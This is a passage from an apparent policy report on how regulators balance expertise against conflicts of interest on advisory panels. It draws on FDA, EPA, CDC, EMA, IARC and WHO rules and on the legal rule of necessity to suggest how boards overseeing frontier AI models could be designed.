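Cooper and Golec tried to answer that question for the drug committees by treating the 2007 Act, which forced the FDA to grant fewer waivers, as a natural experiment, a change that researchers study but did not make. Congress passed the Act in response to criticism of conflicted advisers, not because of the applications that panels reviewed afterward, so the new limits might explain a change in panels' expertise or votes.

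*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after the Act and that votes for approval rose. Supporters of tighter limits would have expected those votes to fall, because they had worried that conflicted members were too friendly to drug companies.

The rise can't have come simply from removing conflicted members, because they voted much like everyone else. The evidence for this is in an earlier report by the same researchers, *FDA Advisory Committees: An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest* (2013), which covers 5,719 votes on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without 62.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Suppose conflicted experts cast a fifth of the votes. Taking them away would have lowered the approval rate from 62.9% to 62.6%.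 Any increase after 2007 must therefore have come from the people who replaced them, from changes in how the remaining members voted, or from the drugs themselves. (The institute that published the 2013 report had senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline on its board of overseers. That is a reason to check its interpretation, though it doesn't alter the vote counts.)

Cooper and Golec found that conflicted members leaned slightly towards approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly against it under a broader one. If the broader definition is better, members with industry ties were harder to persuade, and excluding them would produce more votes for approval. Under the narrow definition, the Act should have reduced those votes a little.

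Cooper and Golec found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, including their level of expertise, drove their votes. Having fewer specialists on a panel may therefore explain the rise in approvals, since a specialist who has run many trials may notice a flaw that a less experienced member misses. A draft of the paper, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, also mentions links with advocacy groups as an influence on votes, so a change in the number of members with such links could have contributed.

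Several other explanations are plausible:

- The drugs may have been different. The FDA chooses which applications to send to a panel, and a run of stronger ones would raise the approval rate whoever was voting.
- Panels may have been unusually cautious just before the Act. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and the press criticized the FDA for the waivers it had given to members who backed the drug. Some of the later rise could be a return to normal.
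- The way panels voted changed too. In 2008 the FDA recommended that members vote at the same time instead of one after another, which makes it harder for them to follow an early dissenter.
- Prominent scientists may have stayed away because of the publicity and paperwork, including some who had no conflicts. Expertise would then have fallen by more than the limits on waivers required.

The Act applied to every FDA committee at once, which left no unaffected committee for comparison. The case that the Act reduced expertise and increased approvals would be strongest if both changes were largest on the committees that had previously relied most on waivers.

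The extra votes for approval also may not have been mistakes, since a panel that had been turning down good drugs would improve by approving more. Cooper and Golec compared votes with outside benchmarks in a 2015 report. According to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015), recommendations in favor of a drug matched the benchmarks more often when they came from committees with conflicted members. That would support keeping such members, but one benchmark was the FDA's own decision, which usually follows the panel.

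The fall in expertise is the better supported of the two results because it is consistent with ERG's findings and doesn't require assuming which drugs deserved approval. How much the loss harmed the FDA's decisions is still unknown.

### Grant reviewers who are close to the topic

The clearest attempt to weigh expertise against bias comes from research funding. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees of scientists judge grant applications, and some members work in the same area as the applicant. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about applications in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), specifies that the bias favored those applications.

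A reviewer judging proposals in her own field may score a weak one high enough to be funded. But she may also recognize that another relies on a method that failed years ago, which a reviewer from a distant field would miss.

Li concludes that the benefits of expertise are at least as large as the harm from bias. Choosing only impartial reviewers could therefore make funding decisions worse. But the two were close enough that a moderately larger bias could make the harm greater.

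The bias Li found at the NIH was a preference for one's own field. That preference came with the reviewers' knowledge, so an agency can't easily get the expertise without the bias. Financial ties to industry are easier to separate from expertise. An expert may learn something by joining a company's advisory board, but owning its shares gives her a reason to favor the company without teaching her anything. Li's result is therefore a good argument against excluding people for being close to a subject, but a much weaker one for letting them keep a financial stake in it.

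Bias can also do harm that a study of existing applications will miss. Li points out in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* that a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field or institution may put less effort into her research and her application. A summary by the American Economic Association adds that a clubby field may put off students from minority groups or rural institutions before they apply. A small AI developer might respond similarly if it expected former employees of its largest rivals to judge its models.

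How much a panel loses by excluding an expert depends on whether she mainly contributes a vote or helps the other members understand the evidence. If each of 13 members independently has a 70% chance of judging a product correctly, the majority will be right about 93.8% of the time. Replacing one member with an expert who is right 80% of the time raises this only to 94.6%, because a single vote rarely decides the result. If her explanations instead raise every member's chance of being right to 75%, including her own, the majority will be right about 97.6% of the time.

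In this example, she contributes mostly by telling her colleagues what she knows, which she could do as a guest speaker without a vote. But she could also pass on a bias that way, unless someone else there knows enough to challenge her.

### Which experts does a rule exclude?

An exclusion rule affects what kinds of experts remain as well as how many. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said this would strengthen members' independence.

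The EPA's ban on advisers who held its grants had some basis, since a scientist who depends on an agency for money may hesitate to criticize it. It fell mostly on university scientists. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains that they depend on grants, while industry scientists get their research money from their employers. EPA grants are also highly competitive, and a National Academy of Sciences review of one category found that half the grants it analyzed had produced at least one of the most highly cited papers in their field. The EPA set no comparable limits for industry representatives, according to Gottlieb (2020) in *Big win in court!*, written for the lead plaintiff in one of the lawsuits, so people paid by the companies it regulated could still serve.

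The first legal challenges failed. Jackson Kelly's *Courts Reject Challenges to Directive Prohibiting EPA Grant Recipients* describes two cases that district courts dismissed, one because an environmental group hadn't shown that the ban had injured it. But in February 2020 a federal judge ruled that the EPA had failed to justify the policy. In April the court struck it down and barred the agency from using it to exclude grant recipients as a class, as National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* reported.

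A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. also ruled against the EPA that month. Judge David Tatel wrote that the directive never addressed whether it might exclude the most qualified candidates, even though the agency had judged grant recipients good enough to win competitive funding. E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’* notes that he was deciding whether the EPA had explained itself, not whether the ban really reduced the pool of experts. In June the agency said it would not contest the February ruling (Reilly, 2020, *EPA gives up on barring grantees from science advisory panels*).

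These rulings suggest that a US agency can't adopt a blanket exclusion without considering the expertise it will lose. They don't give grant recipients a right to sit on committees, and a better-argued ban might have survived. An AI oversight body could easily repeat the EPA's mistake by barring researchers who receive government or charitable grants for safety work while seating people paid by a developer.

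In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, went further by dismissing all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, over conflicts that few of them had. ACSH's *Radical Transparency or Spin?* quotes what he claimed in explaining the dismissals, including that most members had received "substantial funding from pharmaceutical companies". He had also said that 97% of members had conflicts, citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine.

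Kanter and colleagues checked this against the committee's disclosures. The share of members reporting a financial conflict at an average meeting fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. Most of the reported ties were research support, and since 2016 fewer than 1% of members had reported ties that affected their personal income, such as consulting fees or shares. Only one of the 17 dismissed members had reported a potential conflict, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted*. She had run vaccine trials and recused herself from decisions on the vaccines she studied.

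Members disclosed their own ties, so the true rate could be higher. The USC Schaeffer Center, where two of the three researchers work, says the figures may instead be too high, because some members reported past funding or general research grants that the government doesn't treat as conflicts. The third researcher, Peter Lurie, runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which has long campaigned for stricter conflict rules and had no obvious motive to play the problem down. Even if the true rate were four times the reported one, a committee of 17 would have had three or four conflicted members. The agency could have recused them from individual meetings and kept everyone else.

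The committee still had members with financial ties after the dismissals. Two of the new members, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck, according to BioSpace's *Experts Say Axed ACIP’s Conflicts of Interest Are ‘a Red Herring’*. These ties give them a reason to lean against vaccines, but a count of only payments from vaccine companies would not include them.

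The loss of expertise is easier to see on the CDC's vaccine committee than at the FDA, where it has to be inferred from publication counts. CIDRAP's *Quality of decisions made by CDC vaccine advisers has nose-dived* describes a study that rated the committee's policymaking with a standard tool for assessing national vaccine panels. The committee had a perfect score before the dismissals and a lower one afterwards. Former voting members conducted the study, so they were comparing their successors' work with their own or their colleagues'.

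Brian Murphy, a federal judge with no such stake, ruled in March 2026 that Kennedy had broken the legal requirement for balanced advisory committees and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. He blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside votes the new committee had taken, including one to downgrade the recommendation for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns. The government appealed only the decision on the appointees. At a hearing in October, some of the appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had properly justified that part of his order, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had canceled two meetings, and the government said the committee lacked the quorum to make recommendations on flu shots.

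## When does the law let a conflicted decision-maker act because no one else can?

A body that recuses too many of its members can lose the power to act. In the extreme case, where no one else has the power to decide, the rule of necessity allows a disqualified decision-maker to act. The rationale is that people have a right to a decision on their legal claims, which they could not exercise if every possible judge had to withdraw. A hearing before a conflicted judge is bad, but if there is no hearing, whoever benefits from the status quo wins by default.

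The legal rule of necessity lets a conflicted person take part in a decision only if there is no lawful way to reach one without them. The word "necessity" is easy to misuse in arguments about expertise, where it can have a much weaker meaning. When the FDA called a member's expertise necessary in its January 2025 waiver, it meant roughly that the panel would be worse without it.

English judges developed the rule as an exception to the principle that nobody may judge his own case. Its earliest recorded use was in 1430, when the chancellor of Oxford University was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party, because there was no provision for appointing anyone else. The most famous American example is *United States v. Will* (1980). Some federal judges sued after Congress cancelled or reduced their cost-of-living raises in four consecutive years, because the Constitution forbids cutting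 a judge's pay. Every federal judge who could hear the case, including the Supreme Court justices, had a stake in judicial salaries. A federal statute required judges to withdraw from cases in which they had a financial interest, but the justices concluded that Congress had not meant the statute to leave people without a court. They ruled for the judges on only two of the four years.

### The conditions for using the rule

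A conflicted decision-maker can act out of necessity only if no substitute is available. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1965), an appeals court had found that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, was disqualified because he had prejudged a case, and it told the FTC to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court instead sent it back for the commission to continue without the chairman. He could not claim that necessity required him to take part, because his colleagues could decide without him.

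The conflicted body must also be the only one with the power to decide. *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948) concerned a pricing system under which every cement company quoted the same delivered price at any given place, wherever its mill was. The FTC had studied the system and reported on it to Congress. When it later brought a case against the industry, Marquette, one of the cement companies, asked the whole commission to step aside, arguing that its members had already made up their minds. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that all of them had thought the system illegal, but still let them decide the case.

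One of its reasons was that Congress had provided no substitute commissioners and had given no other agency the power to hold hearings and issue orders against unfair trade practices. Marquette pointed out that the Justice Department could enforce the main antitrust law, and the Attorney General later sued the same companies in a Denver court. But some unfair practices don't violate that law, and only the FTC could issue an order against those. Necessity can therefore apply even when a second agency could investigate the same conduct, as long as no one else can make the same legal decision.

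Marquette's argument would also have had an absurd result. By studying the pricing system, as Congress required, the FTC would have made the companies immune from any order to stop using it. An AI oversight body would face the same problem if publishing a critical report on a developer's safety testing disqualified it from judging that developer's next model.

*Cement Institute* is weaker support for letting someone with money at stake decide. The commissioners had opinions rather than investments, and the justices first found that those opinions did not necessarily make the commissioners closed-minded. The companies had been free to cross-examine witnesses and present evidence, and had presented volumes of it. The justices also distinguished an earlier case in which a judge had a direct financial interest in convicting the defendant.

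Finally, a conflicted person may do no more than the situation requires. In the English case *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling in favor of a canal company because he owned shares in it. But it accepted his signature on the document that allowed the appeal, because nobody else could sign it. In Massachusetts, a mayor whose husband is a city firefighter can't negotiate the firefighters' contract. The law lets mayors appoint someone else to negotiate, so she may use the rule of necessity to choose that person and must then stay out of the matter.

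An English judge stated this condition more fully in a case about a casino manager, which later reached the European Court of Human Rights as *Kingsley v. the United Kingdom* (2002). Members who can lawfully withdraw must do so. Those who can't must do their best to avoid bias, and the body must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of it.

### When board members compete with the person they judge

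Members of a regulatory board may have a financial reason to rule against the person in front of them. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board was considering charges of unprofessional conduct against optometrists employed by the company Lee Optical. All of the board's members were in private practice. They wanted to bar corporate employees, who made up half the optometrists in the state, and doing so could have sent many patients to the members and their colleagues.

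A lower court stopped the board's proceedings, and the justices agreed that that court was entitled to find the members' financial interest disqualifying. But they sent the case back because Alabama's highest court had meanwhile decided that state law allowed optometrists to work for corporations.

The whole board had a conflict, as the federal judges did in *Will*, yet necessity didn't allow it to act. The official summary of the ruling doesn't mention the doctrine. A plausible explanation for the difference is that Alabama could have found other people to decide. Nobody could appoint a federal judge who had no interest in judicial pay, but a state can put someone other than a private optometrist on an optometry board. The board had also taken Lee Optical to a state court, so the state had another place to enforce its law.

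Six years later, in *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that reserved a majority of seats on the state's optometry board for members of one professional association. Rogers, who did not belong to it, had a right to a fair hearing if the board brought disciplinary charges against him, but it had brought none. So the law may let a profession dominate a board but prevent that board from judging a competitor. A frontier AI board drawn from three developers might lawfully draft testing standards but be barred from deciding whether a fourth developer could release its model.

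### Quorums and drawing lots

State ethics rules have turned the doctrine into a procedure, mainly for boards and councils that would otherwise lack a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act. California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) administers one of the most detailed versions. Under the FPPC's *Legally Required Participation* (2025), an official with a financial interest may take part only if no one else could make the decision consistently with the law that authorizes it.

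The official, or an employee acting for them, must first disclose the type of interest and its source, including the company's name if the interest is an investment. They must also explain why nobody else can lawfully decide. For a decision in open session, the disclosure and explanation must come before the vote and become part of the public record.

California then allows back only as many conflicted members as the body needs, and they must be chosen at random. They stay on for all related proceedings for as long as the body needs them, so the draw can't be repeated whenever someone dislikes the panel. The state has become stricter about random selection over time. An opinion by the California Attorney General (1995) quotes a tax board's rule that made drawing lots the preferred method but also allowed other fair methods. The FPPC's *Regulation 18705* (2023), a draft amendment to the statewide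 rule, changed random selection from an option to a requirement.

Massachusetts is more permissive because once the rule of necessity properly applies, every disqualified member may return after disclosing the conflict. A disqualified member must normally leave the room, and the state's ethics commission treats necessity as a last resort, according to the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Olszewski v. Berube* (1995). The difference can decide who controls the result. If a board has seven members, a quorum of four, and five members with conflicts, all five could return and outvote the other two.

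| | California | Massachusetts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicted members who may return | 2, drawn by lot | All 5 |
| Total members who may vote | 4 | 7 |
| Votes needed for a simple majority | 3 | 4 |
| Can the conflicted members win without anyone else? | No | Yes |

On the California board, at least one member without a conflict has to support any decision. That is a substantial protection, but the board loses three people's knowledge. Drawing lots also gives each of the five conflicted members a 40% chance of returning, even if one understands the matter far better than the rest or has the largest financial stake. A chair who could choose would probably pick members with more expertise and smaller stakes, but could also pick an ally, and outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened.

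In both states, necessity doesn't allow a conflicted member to return to break a tie, because a tied vote is itself an outcome and usually leaves things as they were. It also doesn't allow the member to return just because an unconflicted colleague is home sick. The board normally has to wait for that colleague, although Massachusetts makes an exception if the law sets a deadline for the decision.

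If a decision needs more votes than usual, both states use that higher number to decide whether enough members are available. In California, this can let a single conflicted member block a decision. If the seven-member board needs five votes to approve something and only two members have no conflict, three conflicted members return to join them, and all five must agree.

These rules mostly deal with local government, where a conflict can easily affect a whole council. The Massachusetts Municipal Association described a case in which the state's ethics commission advised that officials with municipal health insurance could not vote on whether their town should adopt a law changing that insurance. If this left a council without a quorum, the council could use the rule of necessity without having to show that its members were experts in health insurance.

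### Judging one company or writing a general rule

US courts are stricter about an opinion formed in advance when an agency is judging a particular company than when it is making a general rule. The same distinction affects how US law treats financial interests.

In the late 1970s, advertisers tried to remove FTC chairman Michael Pertschuk from a proceeding to write rules on television advertising for children. A trial court agreed that he had prejudged the issues. It relied on a case in which an FTC commissioner had commented publicly on a charm school's advertising while the school's case was before the commission. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in *Association of National Advertisers* (1979). It held that an official must leave a rulemaking only if there is clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the result.

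That standard is very hard to meet. An official can hold strong views, and can have expressed them in public, as long as evidence could still change them. This leniency makes sense for people who write rules, because governments often appoint them for their views on policy, and a ban on holding any would exclude most people who had thought seriously about the subject. When an agency judges one company, the dispute is more often about what that company did, and having decided that in advance is harder to justify.

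The same officials sometimes write the rules and decide cases against individual companies, as in the Tenth Circuit's *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). The Consumer Product Safety Commission wrote a safety standard for small, powerful magnets, which children had swallowed, and also brought a case against Zen, one of the companies selling them. An administrative judge found that Zen's magnets were not a substantial hazard if they came with suitable warnings and age recommendations, but the commissioners overruled the judge.

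Three of the commissioners had spoken about the magnets while voting on the standard. One, Robert Adler, had said children would remain at risk of serious injury or death however strong the warnings were. A trial court thought this showed bias against Zen. The Tenth Circuit disagreed, because Adler was addressing a question he had to answer as part of the rulemaking. He had also said immediately afterwards that he was not judging Zen's case, which he hadn't yet seen.

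Courts ask whether an official has prejudged such a case or reasonably appears to have done so, and they consider where the official spoke as well as what the official said. They are more suspicious of unnecessary remarks made outside official duties, such as in an election campaign. An AI commissioner could therefore conclude in a rulemaking that current safety tests are inadequate and later judge a developer that uses them. She would run a much bigger risk of disqualification if she posted on social media that the developer's new model should never be released.

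The Tenth Circuit noted that if one commissioner's participation had been unlawful, it would have invalidated the whole commission's decision, because a court couldn't know whether she had influenced the other two. This is a practical reason to resolve doubts about a member before the hearing starts.

The closed-mind standard applies only to an official's opinions, so it doesn't excuse a financial conflict. Being open-minded doesn't entitle someone with a million dollars of shares in a developer to write testing requirements for frontier models. The judges in *Zen Magnets* also cited a legal treatise, according to which actual bias is most likely when the decision-maker has a personal stake in the outcome.

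### Does a shortage of experts count as necessity?

An ordinary advisory committee could almost never use the rule of necessity, because its members only advise and the agency can replace them. Suppose only six people outside a developer fully understand how it trained a new model, and all six own shares in the developer. The agency would have a serious problem, but it could still lawfully decide with worse advice. It could also invite one of the six as a guest speaker.

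The argument is harder when a law requires the agency to consult a committee before acting, because the lack of a quorum could then block the agency. Most shortages of members still wouldn't justify letting conflicted members serve. The CDC's vaccine committee, for example, lacked a quorum because of a court order, not financial conflicts. If an official can appoint new members in time, the agency has an alternative to bringing back conflicted ones.

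A small board with its own legal powers might qualify. For example, a three-member board might have sole authority to stop the release of a frontier model and have to act within 60 days. Two members used to work for the developer and hold shares that the developer's rules bar them from selling. The law names no alternates, and one member is not a quorum. If the model may be released unless the board objects, recusing both members would leave the board unable to stop their former employer from releasing it. Under rules like California's, one of the two, chosen by lot, could return to take part in the decision.

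This is the strongest case for necessity in AI oversight, and it depends on a badly designed law. Legislators could avoid the problem by naming alternates or allowing temporary appointments. They could also bar a model's release if the board can't act, although that would help the developer's competitors, who might also have ties to board members.

US federal officials have even less room to rely on necessity, because an official who could get a waiver can't easily claim there is no other lawful way to decide. It is doubtful whether necessity could protect an official whose agency had refused a waiver.

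Waivers and necessity also have different justifications. An agency deciding whether to grant a waiver based on need should consider how much the person knows and how large her stake is. Necessity applies when no one else can legally decide. A board member with a vote may therefore qualify even if he knows nothing about AI, and expertise can't qualify someone who has no legal power to decide. The size of the conflict also matters less under necessity, since all the judges in *Will* were ruling on their own salaries.

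Treating scarce expertise as legal necessity would therefore be a mistake, because it would let an agency skip the comparison that a waiver requires, without showing that nobody else could decide. A government that wants people with industry ties on a board can write that into its rules. The Massachusetts State Ethics Commission's *Exemption Permitting Persons Serving as Members of Public Boards* lets someone in a seat that the law reserves for people with a particular affiliation take full part in setting general policy. One of its stated aims is to make such members easier to find. An AI board could likewise reserve a seat for a developer's employee but exclude that person from decisions about individual models.

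### Necessity in European law

European human rights law has limited how far a government can rely on necessity. Max Kingsley, the casino manager in *Kingsley*, ran a company that owned six of London's 20 licensed casinos. In January 1993, Britain's Gaming Board decided it had enough evidence to conclude that he wasn't a "fit and proper person" to be a director of a casino company. In April 1994, three board members who had joined in that decision held a hearing on whether to revoke the certificates he needed to work in the industry. After seven and a half days of evidence and argument, the board revoked the certificates.

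Kingsley had asked for an independent tribunal. The English courts found no sign that the panel had actually been biased, and said its decision would have stood anyway, because only the board could lawfully decide whether he was fit to hold the certificates and it couldn't delegate the decision to an independent body.

The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his right to an impartial tribunal. A biased first decision can be acceptable if a court can cancel it and send the case to someone impartial. The English courts had no one impartial to send it to, which established necessity in English law but also led the European Court to find a violation. One judge, dissenting in part, thought that necessity was no justification and that either the panel's membership should be changed or a court should be given the power to decide.

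Kingsley received money for legal costs but no compensation for his lost career, because the court could not assume that an impartial panel would have decided differently. The ruling mainly affects governments that set up regulators. If a country bound by the European Convention on Human Rights gives one small board the sole power to license AI developers, it should make sure someone else can decide when the board has a conflict. A panel that only gives advice would probably fall outside this rule, which applies to decisions that determine people's rights and obligations.

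The European Court of Human Rights considered it appropriate to regulate the gambling industry through a Gaming Board panel whose members weren't experts in the industry but had expert officials to advise them. An AI licensing board could work similarly, with impartial members voting and specialists explaining the technical evidence. The specialists' own ties would still need attention, and EU courts have applied the duty of impartiality to experts who advise on medicines.

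None of this gives an international AI body a general right to rely on necessity. *Kingsley* concerned a national regulator and the courts above it, but a body created by treaty may have no court above it. Its members would therefore need to agree in its founding rules on who replaces a conflicted expert and what happens if no replacement is available.

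## How do international scientific bodies use experts who have industry ties?

International scientific bodies already have rules for experts with conflicts of interest, and most allow a role between full membership and exclusion. Some let the expert answer questions and then leave. Others let her write part of a report but not its conclusions, or participate fully once her colleagues know about the tie. Engineers from the affected industries sit as ordinary members on the technical committees of the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

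### Giving evidence at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses drugs for the European Union. Its committees give opinions, and the European Commission decides whether a company may sell each drug. *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024), known as Policy 0044, contains the agency's current conflict rules, which took effect in May 2025. How much an expert may do depends on the kind of tie, whether it has ended and the role she would play.

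EMA counts a job, consulting work or shares as direct interests. Running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, as an "investigator", is an indirect one. These are the main limits on an ordinary committee member:

| Tie to a drug company | While the tie lasts | For three years after it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job, or consulting on general matters | No EMA work at all | No work on that company's drugs |
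| Shares | No EMA work at all | No limit |
| Investigator in a company's trial | No work on that drug or others for the same condition | No work on that drug |
| Company grant to the member's institution | May take part, but not lead the assessment of that company's drugs | No limit |
| Close relative's job or shares | No work on that company's drugs | No limit |

An expert who sells her shares can start work at once, while one who leaves a job must wait three years before judging her old employer's drugs. That makes sense if the concern is future profit from shares and lasting loyalty to an employer. A former employee of an AI developer would often have both ties, and selling her shares would remove only one.

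EMA's rule on trials would be hard to copy for AI. The closest match to a trial investigator is an outside evaluator who tests a model by agreement with its developer. EMA treats a recurring engagement as a current one, and frontier models all compete with one another, much like drugs for the same condition. Under such a rule, an evaluator who regularly tested one developer's models could never help review another developer's.

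EMA has one way to hear from people these rules exclude. If only a few people have the knowledge it needs and they have competing interests, it can invite one as an "expert witness" to testify in writing or in person. The witness is not a member of the group and takes no part in its discussions or conclusions. The witness may attend the meeting only while the company is present, and the company can also ask the witness questions.

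That last condition is a useful safeguard if the witness has ties to a competitor, because the company has a strong reason to expose a slanted answer. It is much less useful if her ties are to the company itself.

### What the Hopveus case changed

EMA tightened its rules after losing a court case, *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA*. The company had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, and EMA's committee on human medicines gave a negative opinion. The company asked the committee to reconsider with advice from the agency's standing group on psychiatry, but EMA convened an ad hoc group of experts instead. The second opinion was also negative, and the Commission refused authorization in July 2020.

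D & A Pharma objected to two members of the ad hoc group, called Experts A and B in the judgment extracts in *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment*, a case summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA). The company mainly argued that a principal investigator for one product should not help to judge a rival product. The Commission and EMA answered that EMA was best placed to balance impartiality against expertise and had done so in detail in its policy. A lower court agreed with them.

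In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal. One member of the group had a conflict of interest that undermined the whole procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). The Court held that EMA could not escape its duty of impartiality by making the company prove that the expert was biased. It accepted that the agency has broad discretion, but required it to apply its conflict policy consistently with the right to impartial treatment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The company also won on a separate ground, EMA's failure to consult the psychiatry group.

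The expert was two steps away from the decision, since the ad hoc group advised a committee that advised the Commission. The procedure was still invalid, despite that distance and the public interest in getting the best scientific advice. An EU body reviewing AI models would be unwise to assume that it can seat an expert with a conflict of interest just because her panel only makes recommendations.

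The case cost EMA very little in legal fees, since the Commission had to pay the company's costs in both courts and the company had to pay EMA's costs in the first. The disruption was more serious. According to EMA's *Hopveus* page, the Commission sent the committee's opinion back to the agency, which was taking steps to implement the judgment. The ruling also delayed approval of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, the first delay of its kind according to Citeline's *Conflicts Of Interest Delay Leqembi’s EU Approval*. LexisNexis' *CJEU annuls Commission refusal of conditional marketing authorisation* (2024) predicted further trouble with rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts also work for drug companies.

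EMA then rewrote Policy 0044. It extended the ban on judging drugs for the same condition, and it now excludes conflicted experts from discussions as well as final deliberations and votes. It also applied the three-year rule for past jobs, consulting and trials to outside specialists, who had faced looser limits than committee members.

### What stricter rules cost EMA

The new policy has had little effect on EMA's standing committees. According to the agency's annual report on independence, EMA's *2025* (2026), only four members of its committees and other groups had an interest that the revised rules made incompatible with membership, and all four gave up that interest to stay. At the end of 2025, people with a direct interest held 17 of the 484 seats on its scientific committees and its bodies for emergencies and shortages.

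The number of experts with indirect interests more than doubled in a year, from 403 to 971 out of a pool of 5,276, mainly because EMA's new policy counts a post at a university or hospital as an indirect interest. Such a post rarely keeps an expert out of a meeting, since universities and hospitals seldom submit applications to EMA.

These figures are less encouraging for AI than they look. EMA's *Outcome of Public consultation on Policy 0044* (2025) explains that most of the committee members who lead the agency's assessments are long-standing employees of national drug regulators. Countries spent decades building that staff, and few have anything similar for frontier models. EMA expected the new rules to cause more difficulty with the outside specialists it calls in for particular questions than with its committee members. To find those specialists, it is looking beyond doctors who have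 run trials to those who treat patients with the condition. The agency has said its next annual report will cover its use of expert witnesses and its access to expertise, which should show whether this approach is working.

EMA also checks what experts declare, whereas the FDA relies on its members' own reports. In 2025 EMA compared the declarations of 934 new experts with their CVs and found errors in 46. Fifteen of the 46 experts had left out a recent job, consulting role or trial that appeared on their CV. The check is evidently worth the small effort, but it can't find a tie that someone has left off both documents. Two other experts had undeclared interests that barred them from EMA's work. One disposed of the interest and the other stopped working for the agency.

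### Supplying facts but not conclusions at IARC

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), assesses whether substances and other exposures can cause cancer. It assigns this work to groups of scientists selected partly for having no conflicts of interest. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) contains the rules for the groups' meetings, and IARC's July newsletter still linked to that version (IARC, 2026).

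IARC can bring in someone with critical knowledge but a disqualifying conflict of interest as an "invited specialist". She may join the discussions, which gives her more influence than an expert witness at EMA. She may draft text for the section on exposure, which covers how industry makes and uses a substance and how people come into contact with it. But she can't chair a meeting, write about the cancer evidence or take part in the evaluation.

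A chemical company's engineer may know better than any academic how workers handle a solvent, and the group can use that knowledge without asking him whether the solvent causes tumors. Separating description from judgment would be harder for a frontier model, because a description of its safeguards can provide much of the evidence on whether it is safe, whereas a description of a factory provides little evidence on whether a chemical causes cancer.

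IARC often holds meetings without invited specialists. It planned to have none alongside the 14 working group members at its March 2026 meeting, according to IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* (2025). IARC's *Preliminary List of Participants* (2026) for a June meeting on three chemicals used mainly to soften plastics lists 23 members and no invited specialists.

The June meeting had four observers, all with declared industry ties. One worked for an ExxonMobil research company and another represented two plastics trade associations. IARC lets observers speak only when the chair invites them to and gives them no part in drafting or evaluation.

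The American Chemistry Council, which lobbies for US chemical companies, has complained that IARC relegates experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status because it assumes they have conflicts. The council has a stake in the matter, and one of its panels paid an observer's travel costs for the June meeting. IARC's formal test is whether a scientist has a conflict, not who employs her. But a scientist who works for a company that makes the substance under review will fail that test however good she is, so the complaint is partly right about the effect. The best reply is that IARC can still invite her as a specialist if it needs her expertise.

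IARC can apply strict conflict rules because its working groups generally consider only publicly available studies, so an outsider with the right training can examine the same evidence as a company toxicologist. Developers hold much of the evidence about frontier models, and an AI panel that excluded everyone with inside knowledge might not know which test results to ask for. Requiring developers to hand over their evidence would therefore make strict conflict rules much more workable.

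IARC looks for experts who have published on the subject, so members of a working group often have to assess their own research. IARC makes sure that someone who had no part in a study writes or reviews its summary, and that such a person leads the discussion. An AI panel could do the same when one of its members helped run a test under review. The panel would keep the member's knowledge without letting her judge her own work.

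### Partial participation at the WHO

The WHO's general rules for expert advisers are more flexible than IARC's. The WHO manual doesn't automatically exclude experts who declare an interest. Under the WHO guidelines on declarations of interests, staff first ask whether the interest is relevant and significant. They normally look back four years and count a shareholding as significant if it is worth more than $5,000.

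If the interest may matter, staff weigh how strongly it could influence the expert against the safeguards available. They also consider what she would contribute and whether someone else could do so. They can then choose among three measures:

- **Conditional participation:** she takes a full part, and the WHO discloses her interest to the other participants and in the meeting's report. This is mainly for minor interests.
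- **Partial exclusion:** she misses the part of the work that her interest affects.
- **Total exclusion:** she takes no part at all.

For example, an expert who once received a small speaking fee might take part in a whole meeting on diagnostic tests. Another expert with a patent on one of the tests might sit out the discussion of that test, and an employee of the leading manufacturer might not attend the meeting.

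The 2014 guidelines let the WHO exclude an expert from a decision but keep her in the preceding discussion. The declaration form described by WHO (2020) is stricter, because partial exclusion covers both the decision and the relevant part of the meeting. Under that wording, she would be absent when her colleagues most needed her explanations.

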